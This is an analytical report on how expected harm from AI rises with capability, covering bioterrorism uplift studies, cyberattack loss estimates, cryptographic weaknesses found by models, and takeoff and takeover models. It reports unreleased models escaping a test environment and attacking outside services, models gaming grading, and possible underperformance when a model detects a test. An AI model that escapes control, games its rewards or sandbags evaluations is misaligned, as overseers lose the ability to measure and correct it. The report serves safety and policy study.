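The expected annual harm from AI misuse is the number of attacks people attempt in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a successful attack does. A more capable system can raise all three, and defences can lower them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to both computer security and biology. It gives rough numbers for computer attacks, which happen constantly and leave records. It gives no figures for the frequency or harm of biological attacks, because there is almost no modern record of sophisticated ones. Estimates of biological risk therefore rest largely on the judgement of experts and forecasters.

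### Who could make a pathogen and who would try

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The calculation starts with the number of people who have the skill and would get past existing controls. Righetti multiplies this by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

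Without help from AI, about 89,000 people could make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then supposes that AI enables a further 10 percent of people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering to do so, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to about 981,000, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The chance rises less because Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates, a fifth of whom already had the skill, are five to fifteen times as likely to try as the less specialised people who make up nearly all of the increase. If each new group to gain the skill is less inclined to attack than the one before, expected harm rises more slowly than the number of people with the skill.

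Righetti estimates that expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and values the increase at roughly $100 billion. The 90 percent range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the estimates and put the rise somewhat lower, from 2,000 to 8,000. If AI helped people discover new dangerous viruses, Righetti's own figure would rise to 50,000.

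### A forecast on either side of a capability level

The most direct estimate of a step in expected harm comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, but it rose to 1.5 percent when experts were told to assume that AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The estimates rose by about as much for several other AI capabilities, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

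Raising the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. With Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it adds 30,000. At the value per death implied by Righetti's $100 billion, the increase costs society between $10 billion and $250 billion a year.

The experts' answers give only two points on the curve, so they don't show its shape between them. All 30,000 deaths might be added at the point where AI matches the virologists, which would be a step. Or they might be added evenly over the ten units of capability before that, at 3,000 deaths per unit. Marginal damage would then be constant over that range, so b would be zero and the slope formula would favour a tax.

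The experts' forecasts may also reflect more than the virology capability they were asked about. The study asked them to suppose that AI had reached the stated level by early 2026 and then to forecast 2028. Most of them had expected that level only after 2030, so they would infer that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought and would be stronger still by 2028. Some of the increase in their forecasts would then be due to those later systems.

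In fact, AI had already reached that level. OpenAI's o3 model matched the top-performing virologists when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested it in April 2025. If the experts had been right that risk jumps at that level, later forecasts should have been near 1.5 percent. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts some months later (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were a different group, and some may not have known about o3, but the result is still evidence against a large jump in risk at that test score.

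Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecast would change with the results of a trial in which novices with AI try to complete three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. The median annual risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the novices succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did. Risk therefore rises almost linearly with novice success. Each further percentage point of success adds 0.020 percentage points of annual risk between 5 and 25 percent, and 0.024 between 25 and 50 percent. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the cost of one more point of novice success rises only from about $4 billion to $5 billion a year.

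This curve plots harm against what novices can do, so a step in frontier capability appears on it only if novice success also jumps. The differences between individual forecasters were also much larger than the bend in the curve. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a two-hundredfold gap. Some may believe in a sharp step but disagree about where it is, and combining their answers would smooth it out, just as uncertainty about its location does.

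### Trials with novices

The trial behind those questions had already taken place. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Participants were taught only safety and how to use AI. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

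So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. For the core sequence, the top of the range was 2.35 times the success rate without AI, which would raise it from 6.6 percent to about 15.5 percent. On the forecasters' curve, even that increase would add only about 0.2 percentage points to annual risk.

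The forecasters had expected 27 percent of the people with AI to succeed. After they learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They predicted that the success rate in a repeat of the trial would rise gradually, from 7 percent in 2026 to 11 percent in 2030. These predictions warrant some caution, because the earlier group of experts expected the virology test result several years later than it came.

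Novices gain much more from AI when the work happens entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were up to 90 percent better than human experts at advising on failed experiments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute also found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those without it.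 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies, concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that people get only from practice. If that is right, better advice would not close the gap. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the conversations and notebooks from the trial and found that bad advice explained part of the failure. In one task, 60 of the 77 people with AI got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 ended up using a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. If better advice had led all 60 to a workable combination and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did.

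That figure is probably too high, since people who overcame bad advice were likely more able than the rest. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, so a trial from the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about the systems of December 2026. Its result may be the low point from which a rise has since begun.

### Barriers in series

A biological attack has several stages, and failure at any one stops it. Anterola and colleagues separate the stages limited mainly by information from those limited mainly by physical work, materials or practical skill. AI has already removed most of the information barrier, so further gains there can add little. AI scores on tests of planning knowledge, for example, have reached their ceiling.

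An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on the curve. Suppose an attack needs information, which the attacker gets right half the time, and two physical stages that each succeed 10 percent of the time. The attack then has a 0.5 percent chance of success. Perfect information only doubles that to 1 percent. If AI then raises the success rate of each physical stage from 10 to 50 percent, the overall chance rises from 1 to 25 percent. Expected harm would rise a little, level off, and then rise much more steeply once AI began to help with physical work. A regulator that estimated b from the level part of the curve would badly underestimate it.

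Anterola and colleagues list developments that could start the steep rise in expected harm, including laboratory robots, AI systems that monitor experiments and give advice in real time, and biological design software. They also note that attackers can sometimes choose between routes. A seemingly firm barrier may then block only one route, and the chance of success is higher than the product of the probabilities of passing each barrier.

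Trials with experts have not so far shown a steady rise in how much newer models help. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4 multiplied the quality of experts' plans by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Testers judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and a model that detected the test might have performed below its ability.

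For biology, the evidence favours a gradual rise in expected harm over a sudden jump at the capability levels that models have reached. The strongest reason is that harm depends on many people of differing skill and willingness, who would reach the point of causing harm at different times. The strongest reason for doubt is the chain of barriers, which could hide a steep rise at higher capability levels. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole chain, still has room to measure improvement and has outside validation, so a regulator might not notice that the steep rise had begun.

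### From hacking tests to losses

In computer security, researchers can at least check their estimates against real attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation, built nine attack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each scenario specifies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the amount of damage. They first estimated these values for a world without AI, using case studies and threat reports. They then asked how each would change if AI reached given scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks.

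Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models role-playing as experts gave estimates across the set of scenarios. The language models estimated lower total risk than the people did, especially for harder tasks. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

The best AI of the time raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose significantly again when Murray and colleagues assumed that AI could reliably do every task in both sets. None of the four factors dominated. AI brought more attackers and more attempts, and made each attempt more likely to succeed and more damaging.

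The estimated losses keep rising across the three capability levels, which is consistent with a gradual rise, but three levels are too few to rule out a jump between them. The experts also disagreed more as the tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain near the top, where a regulator would most want to know how steeply harm rises. Models have since reached about 93 percent on Cybench, so one of the two scales ends roughly at the level where 2026 models start. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

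Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from a more recent system, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. They started from a very uncertain estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculated that this cost would rise by about $68 billion a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview over the internet. They chose illustrative values for most of the inputs, so the result is only a rough guide.

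The breakdown of the total is more useful for judging the slope. About $50 billion comes from common crimes such as fraudulent emails and simple malicious software, which criminals already commit in huge numbers and AI helps them commit more often. This harm adds up over many small events, with no obvious capability level at which it would jump. The remaining $18 billion comes from skilled intrusions, in which an attacker has to get all the way through a defended network.

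### What changed with Claude Mythos

A test of that second kind of attack produced an apparent jump. The AI Security Institute and other researchers gave AI agents a simulated company network and a 32-step attack to complete. The last column of the table gives how often a model would finish if every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, calculated from the average number of steps it completed.

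| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks | Expected share of complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 46% |

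No model had completed the attack before April 2026, when two did. Anterola and colleagues regard this as a real change of regime and propose it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. But the average number of steps completed had been rising for months, from 11 to 16 to 22. As in the earlier multi-step example, steady gains in reliability would produce a late, rapid rise in complete attacks. A model needs to raise its reliability per step from about 92 percent to 98 percent to increase its average from 11 steps to 22.

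The calculation roughly fits the results. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview together finished 8 of 20 attempts, or 40 percent, compared with an expected 46 percent. Opus 4.6 did worse than expected, failing all ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 22 percent would do the same about 9 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 may therefore already have had substantial ability. Alternatively, some steps may be much harder than the rest, and learning to pass them would look more like a real jump in ability. Fifty-five attempts on one simulated network are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

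Other measures show smaller increases. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview produced five new exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and Opus 4.6 produced two. One outside analysis estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, but its lead at finding flaws was less clear. If losses from skilled intrusions were proportional to the share of attacks completed, the $18 billion for Mythos Preview would imply about $6 billion for GPT-5.5 and almost nothing for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. If losses were proportional to the average number of steps completed, Opus 4.6 would already account for $13 billion.

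Complete attacks are the better guide to harm when an intruder gains nothing until the last step. The average is better when partial access has value, for instance because the intruder can sell it to someone with more skill. In computer security, harm from ordinary crime therefore rises gradually with capability, while harm from serious intrusions rises more steeply. A regulator concerned mainly with serious intrusions has a stronger case for a cap than one concerned with total losses.

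### An ability to break cryptography

Some abilities are closer to being either present or absent. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies told the US government and said the public faced no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

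A mathematical weakness in cryptography is a good candidate for a sudden jump in expected harm. The cryptography protects every system that relies on it until someone finds a practical way to exploit the weakness. Anyone who has the method can then use it against every system that has not switched to different cryptography. The weakness was there all along, so the change comes entirely from the ability to find it.

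Whether this step in capability becomes a step in harm depends on timing. Suppose defenders replace the weak cryptography at a steady rate over M months, and attackers learn to exploit it w months after the switch begins. If the harm each month is proportional to the share of systems still exposed, total harm is proportional to

(M − w)²/(2M)

The table gives the result in months of full exposure, meaning the harm from one month in which every system is vulnerable.

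| Months before attackers have the method | Switch takes 24 months | Switch takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 6.75 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.75 | 0 |

Halving the time the switch takes cuts the harm by half if defenders have no warning, and by 78 percent if they have six months of warning. Warning and speed each help more when defenders have both, which supports the companies' decision to report the weaknesses before releasing the models and to bring their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. However, the slowest systems matter most in this calculation, and the two technology companies can probably switch faster than a hospital or a power station. Switching also cannot protect messages that someone copied earlier and kept.

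The case also suggests that more frontier capability does not always mean more expected harm. Anthropic argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that others will too once their models are good enough. If an attacker would otherwise cross the threshold first, a careful developer reduces expected harm by crossing it early. A cap that held back only the careful developer would then give defenders less warning. This argument fails if the developer cannot keep the method secret, or if others can learn from the announcement where to look. It also depends on having a safe alternative to switch to, which the newer standards provide in this case.

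### Defences that move or flatten the curve

Defences can move a threshold to a higher level of frontier capability or reduce the harm that follows when AI crosses it. Both change the curve, but they have different consequences for the choice between a cap and a tax.

Restricting attackers' access to the best systems raises the frontier capability at which harm begins. If attackers can only use systems six months behind the frontier, and the frontier keeps its recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, it will be 7 points past the dangerous level when attackers reach that level. The curve keeps its shape, so b at the threshold is unchanged. OpenAI took a step towards restricting access with GPT-5.5 by setting up a programme that reserves some uses for approved customers.

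Restrictions have to be strict to have much effect. Anterola and colleagues calculated that keeping the added harm from Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have if the model were open to the public. They know of no evidence that any existing system of identity checks and monitoring achieves this. In biology, Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 percent of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from AI models with safeguards.

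Patches and screening make expected harm rise less steeply by reducing the harm beyond the threshold. The clearest estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's study. In one scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and the median expert put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 percent. The median estimate fell to 0.4 percent if companies kept their leading models closed and stopped users from getting round the safeguards, and if the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths.

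Because b is proportional to the harm at the threshold, it falls by nine-tenths too. In the earlier example, where the threshold's location had a standard deviation of 3, the maximum value of b would fall from 2.7 to about 0.3. That is below 1, the slope of the marginal cost of restraint, so a tax would now be the better choice under the formula at every level of capability. Good safeguards can therefore shift the choice from a cap to a tax, as well as save lives, but only while they hold. A regulator that relaxed its cap because of them would be relying on them both to limit harm and to justify the looser cap.

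In computer security, AI also helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues left this out of their main estimate, then tested how much it might matter. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the extra harm from common crimes, the total would fall from $68 billion to about $31 billion, with the $18 billion from skilled intrusions unchanged. This kind of defence would therefore slow the growth of harm that already rose gently with AI capability, and most of the remaining harm would be the kind that rises steeply.

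Defenses are harder to fix after a biological attack than after a cyberattack. A software company can patch millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer to reach people. Most of the protection against a biological attack therefore has to be in place beforehand, which makes warning time more valuable and harder to use.

### Open release and cheaper copies

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into other tools. If open models lag the frontier by six months, restricted access delays attackers for those six months, but the open release then ends the delay for everyone at once, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Harm that would otherwise have risen gradually with capability can then arrive abruptly. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow the harm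 from open release to exceed the harm from public access through a company's own service.

Lower computing prices make harm rise more steeply with capability because the same money buys more attempts, and with more attempts the chance of success rises more abruptly, as in the earlier 20-step example. Spending more on a single attempt also helps the attacker. On the simulated network, a tenfold larger budget improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A threshold set by testing a model on a small budget will be too high once computing gets cheaper.

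Open release also affects how developers judge the next model. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection tested whether its unreleased model or an existing one, Kimi K3, gave novices more help in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial was meant to help measure marginal risk, which is the danger added by releasing one more model, given what people can already get. It was small, involved no laboratory work and did not produce a statistically significant result.

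Comparing a new model with those already available is the right way to judge a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already get an equally dangerous one. Over many releases, this comparison can mislead. If ten developers in turn publish models that each raise expected harm by 5 percent over the last, each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but together they raise expected harm by 63 percent.

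## Self-accelerating AI research and loss of control

AI can do harm without anyone misusing it, if people lose control of systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. IFP reports that in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. It argues that such failures become more likely to do serious harm if models improve faster than the methods for monitoring them. Models could improve that quickly once AI systems do AI research, because each improvement would speed up the next. This feedback is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a threshold.

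### Returns above and below one

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the feedback with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one copy of an AI system that can do all the work of AI research, and that copy writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to make the system twice as efficient, so the same chips then run two copies. Each further doubling takes more papers, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

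If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows. The first doubling takes 2 papers, which one copy writes in 2 months. The second takes 6 papers, which two copies write in 3 months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four copies write in 4.5 months.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first again takes 2 months, but the second takes 3 papers and 1.5 months, and the third takes 4.5 papers and about 1.1 months. The total stays under 8 months however many doublings there are, so progress would become infinitely fast unless physical limits stopped it first.

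Eth and Davidson summarise this with the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, and twice as many copies share the work. It therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and if r is below 1, each is slower. In the fading example r is about 0.63, and in the accelerating one it is about 1.7. The table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a month.

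| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

Progress eventually slows if r is below 1 and keeps accelerating if r is above 1, but the first year looks much the same whether r is just below or just above 1. For a government planning for that year, whether r is nearer 0.7 or 2 matters much more than whether it is 0.9 or 1.1. Progress that eventually slows can also be dangerous, because even with r at 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year once AI systems could do all of AI research.

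### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these figures count only gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4 after allowing for new abilities and for improvements made after training.

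Computing power was growing throughout the period behind these estimates, and that growth may have caused much of the progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. They give a 30 to 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware if nobody intervened. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson guesses that such an explosion has about a 60 percent chance of producing more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of producing more than ten.

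Training time could also slow AI progress, since each new model may take months to train. But efficiency gains can shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. Developers would have to use part of each efficiency gain for speed instead of capability.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test the objection that experiments need too much computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the shortage limits progress no matter how many researchers there are. A software explosion would then require progress to accelerate even with a constant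 number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. The version that counted raw computing power gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers could easily substitute for chips. The version that counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models gave an elasticity of about zero. Cheaper chips don't let a company run more of these experiments if its largest models grow faster than chip prices fall.

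We cannot tell from the data which version is right. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used a third as much computing power as training in every company and every year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Limited computing power for experiments is still a serious reason to expect lower returns, but nobody has measured how much lower.

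In the newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI research can keep accelerating only if AI becomes more efficient and takes over more tasks, both fast enough. Efficiency gains alone can't sustain the acceleration if humans still have to do essential tasks, because those tasks limit the overall pace. Taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient isn't enough either, because the same chips then have to cover more work.

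For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For the range of tasks that AI can do, the estimate is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The second estimate relies on METR's time horizons and an assumption about how the lengths of research tasks are distributed. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs humans. Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and training, and including it could lower the returns further.

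The two models also differ on where a threshold would lie. In Eth and Davidson's model, the feedback starts when AI can do all of AI research, which is a definite level of capability. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, and acceleration depends on how quickly the remaining human share shrinks. The effect on research therefore builds gradually as capability rises, even if progress later runs away.

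### What AI already does for research

AI has sped up coding far more than it has sped up AI progress. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool, and that code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress was only about twice as fast as before.

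The work that humans still do can explain the gap. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI made it eight times as fast, research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. If AI made nine-tenths of the work eight times as fast, research would go 4.7 times as fast. Steady automation therefore brings most of its speedup late, so modest gains so far are weak evidence that later gains will also be modest.

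AI is also starting to do the less routine parts of research. On one open problem in AI safety, according to IFP, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given similar time. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. A month later, in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), he said that AI progress would speed up in the coming years.

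Clark's company sells the systems in question. IFP notes that full automation might only maintain the present rate of progress, rather than accelerate it, if improvements become harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them (r = 1).

### Abrupt or continuous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, have disagreed for years about how this transition would go. Yudkowsky expects it to be abrupt. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where the chain reaction dies out if each fission triggers slightly less than one more on average, but grows rapidly if it triggers slightly more. He also cites human evolution, since human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and similar in design, yet only humans built a civilisation. Yudkowsky therefore thinks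 AI could have a limited effect on the economy until shortly before it becomes powerful enough to take over.

Christiano set out the opposing case in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an AI system with an enormous effect, someone will probably build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. He answers the point about chimpanzees by noting that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so it could miss large gains in that ability for a long time. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would make such gains as they became possible. He still expects the transition to be fast by any historical standard. He calls it "slow" if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

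The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. Each generation of fission takes a fraction of a second, so a multiplication factor even slightly above one matters immediately. In AI research, a generation is one doubling of software, which might take weeks, and the earlier table shows that values just above and just below one give similar results for many doublings. The point about brains is harder to answer because it concerns a different possibility, that gaining one missing ability makes all the others far more useful.

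Events up to 2026 fit Christiano's picture of the approach better than Yudkowsky's. AI took over coding in stages and was commercially useful at each one. But Christiano was too cautious about the speed of progress at least once. When they compared forecasts in 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This evidence doesn't show what happens once AI does all the research. The explosion Eth and Davidson describe would require only ordinary improvements that come faster and faster, not a sudden jump in ability.

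Yudkowsky's view implies something close to a step in expected harm from loss of control, which stays low until AI research can sustain itself and then jumps to the full cost of a takeover. Nobody knows where the step is, so expected harm rises along a curve instead, as with the smeared threshold. The curve is still steep because the harm is so large. If a takeover cost 10,000 billion dollars and the threshold's location had a standard deviation of 6 units, b would peak at about 67, compared with 1 for the slope of the marginal cost of restraint in the earlier example. The standard deviation would have to reach about 49 units before a tax became the better choice at every level.

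Christiano's view implies a marginal damage curve that rises without a step, with smaller failures in weaker systems providing warning. The curve's steepness then depends on how quickly the probability of takeover rises with capability. Risk can still become high soon on a continuous curve. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading. That danger can grow steadily with capability.

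### Gan's damage curve

Gan gives a complete damage curve for a catastrophe in which humans irreversibly lose control. The curve covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, when AI goes from 0 (automated software engineering) to 1 (better than top human experts) on Gan's capability index.

Gan measures danger by the hazard rate, the chance per month of catastrophe at a given moment, provided none has occurred so far. Part of it is state hazard, the danger of operating a model of a given capability, which accumulates for as long as the model runs. The rest is step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard depends on how far capability moves and not on how long the move takes. Safety research reduces both:

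hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, and speed is the capability gained per month. If the hazard over a period adds up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H).

At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The hazard from each further unit of capability grows exponentially and is nine times as high at the end as at the start, so three-quarters of the total hazard comes in the upper half of the capability scale. Capability also accelerates, because growing computing power and better AI researchers both speed up research. The table follows from Gan's equations.

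| Capability | Months taken | Risk added (percentage points) | Risk added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 11.0 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4.1 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.9 | 22 | 12 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.0 | 23 | 23 |

Each quarter of the capability scale adds somewhat more risk than the one before, and the last adds about twice as much as the first. Because capability also rises about ten times faster in the last quarter, that quarter adds about 21 times as much risk per month as the first. AI passes through the upper half of the scale in only the last three months, so more than half of the risk is added in that time.

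This mild curve in capability still favours a cap if the catastrophe is costly enough. If it costs $10 trillion and the capability scale is divided into ten equal steps, expected damage per step rises from about $380 billion at the start to about $960 billion four-fifths of the way up, an increase of roughly $70 billion with each step. A tax would do better over that range only if the value of capability fell by more than $70 billion per step. Near the top, expected damage per step falls slightly because the catastrophe has probably already happened.

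The inputs are judgments and assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan added the exponential shape, the even split between state and step hazard, and the assumption that AI at the top of the scale does research ten times as fast as AI at the bottom with the same computing power. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the risk. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median AI researcher in surveys gave 5 to 10 percent.

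The share of danger that falls in the last months depends less on these inputs than the total danger does. Even if hazard did not rise with capability, half of it would still fall in the last three months, because half of the capability gain occurs then. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months, the upper half of the scale would take about four months instead of three.

### Limiting the danger or fixing the dates

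Slowing down helps in this model mainly because it gives safety research more time. A month of that research, at its usual 5 percent of computing power, removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan chose this rate to fit another judgment by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator has to write its rule before it learns the true rate.

The rule can limit the hazard itself. Gan considers a ceiling of about 4.9 percent a month, or roughly 1.6 percent for each of three companies. A company that reaches the ceiling slows down and moves the freed computing power into safety research. If that research proves weak, the company has to slow down for longer. Alternatively, the rule can fix how companies divide their computing power, for instance with 7.7 percent for capability research, 25 percent for safety and the rest for customers. Development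 then takes the same time however productive safety research is, but the level of risk is uncertain. Gan likens the choice between these rules to Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities.

The table compares the two rules. Gan adjusts the underlying hazards in each row so that the risk at full speed stays at 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Risk under the ceiling | Delay with fixed shares | Risk with fixed shares |
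|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

The ceiling does surprisingly badly because it limits the danger in each month but not the number of months, so a company that stays just below it for two years still accumulates a great deal of risk. The fixed shares put more computing power into safety from the start, when what companies learn can protect the most future development. But if safety research achieved nothing, the fixed shares would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would operate dangerous models for longer.

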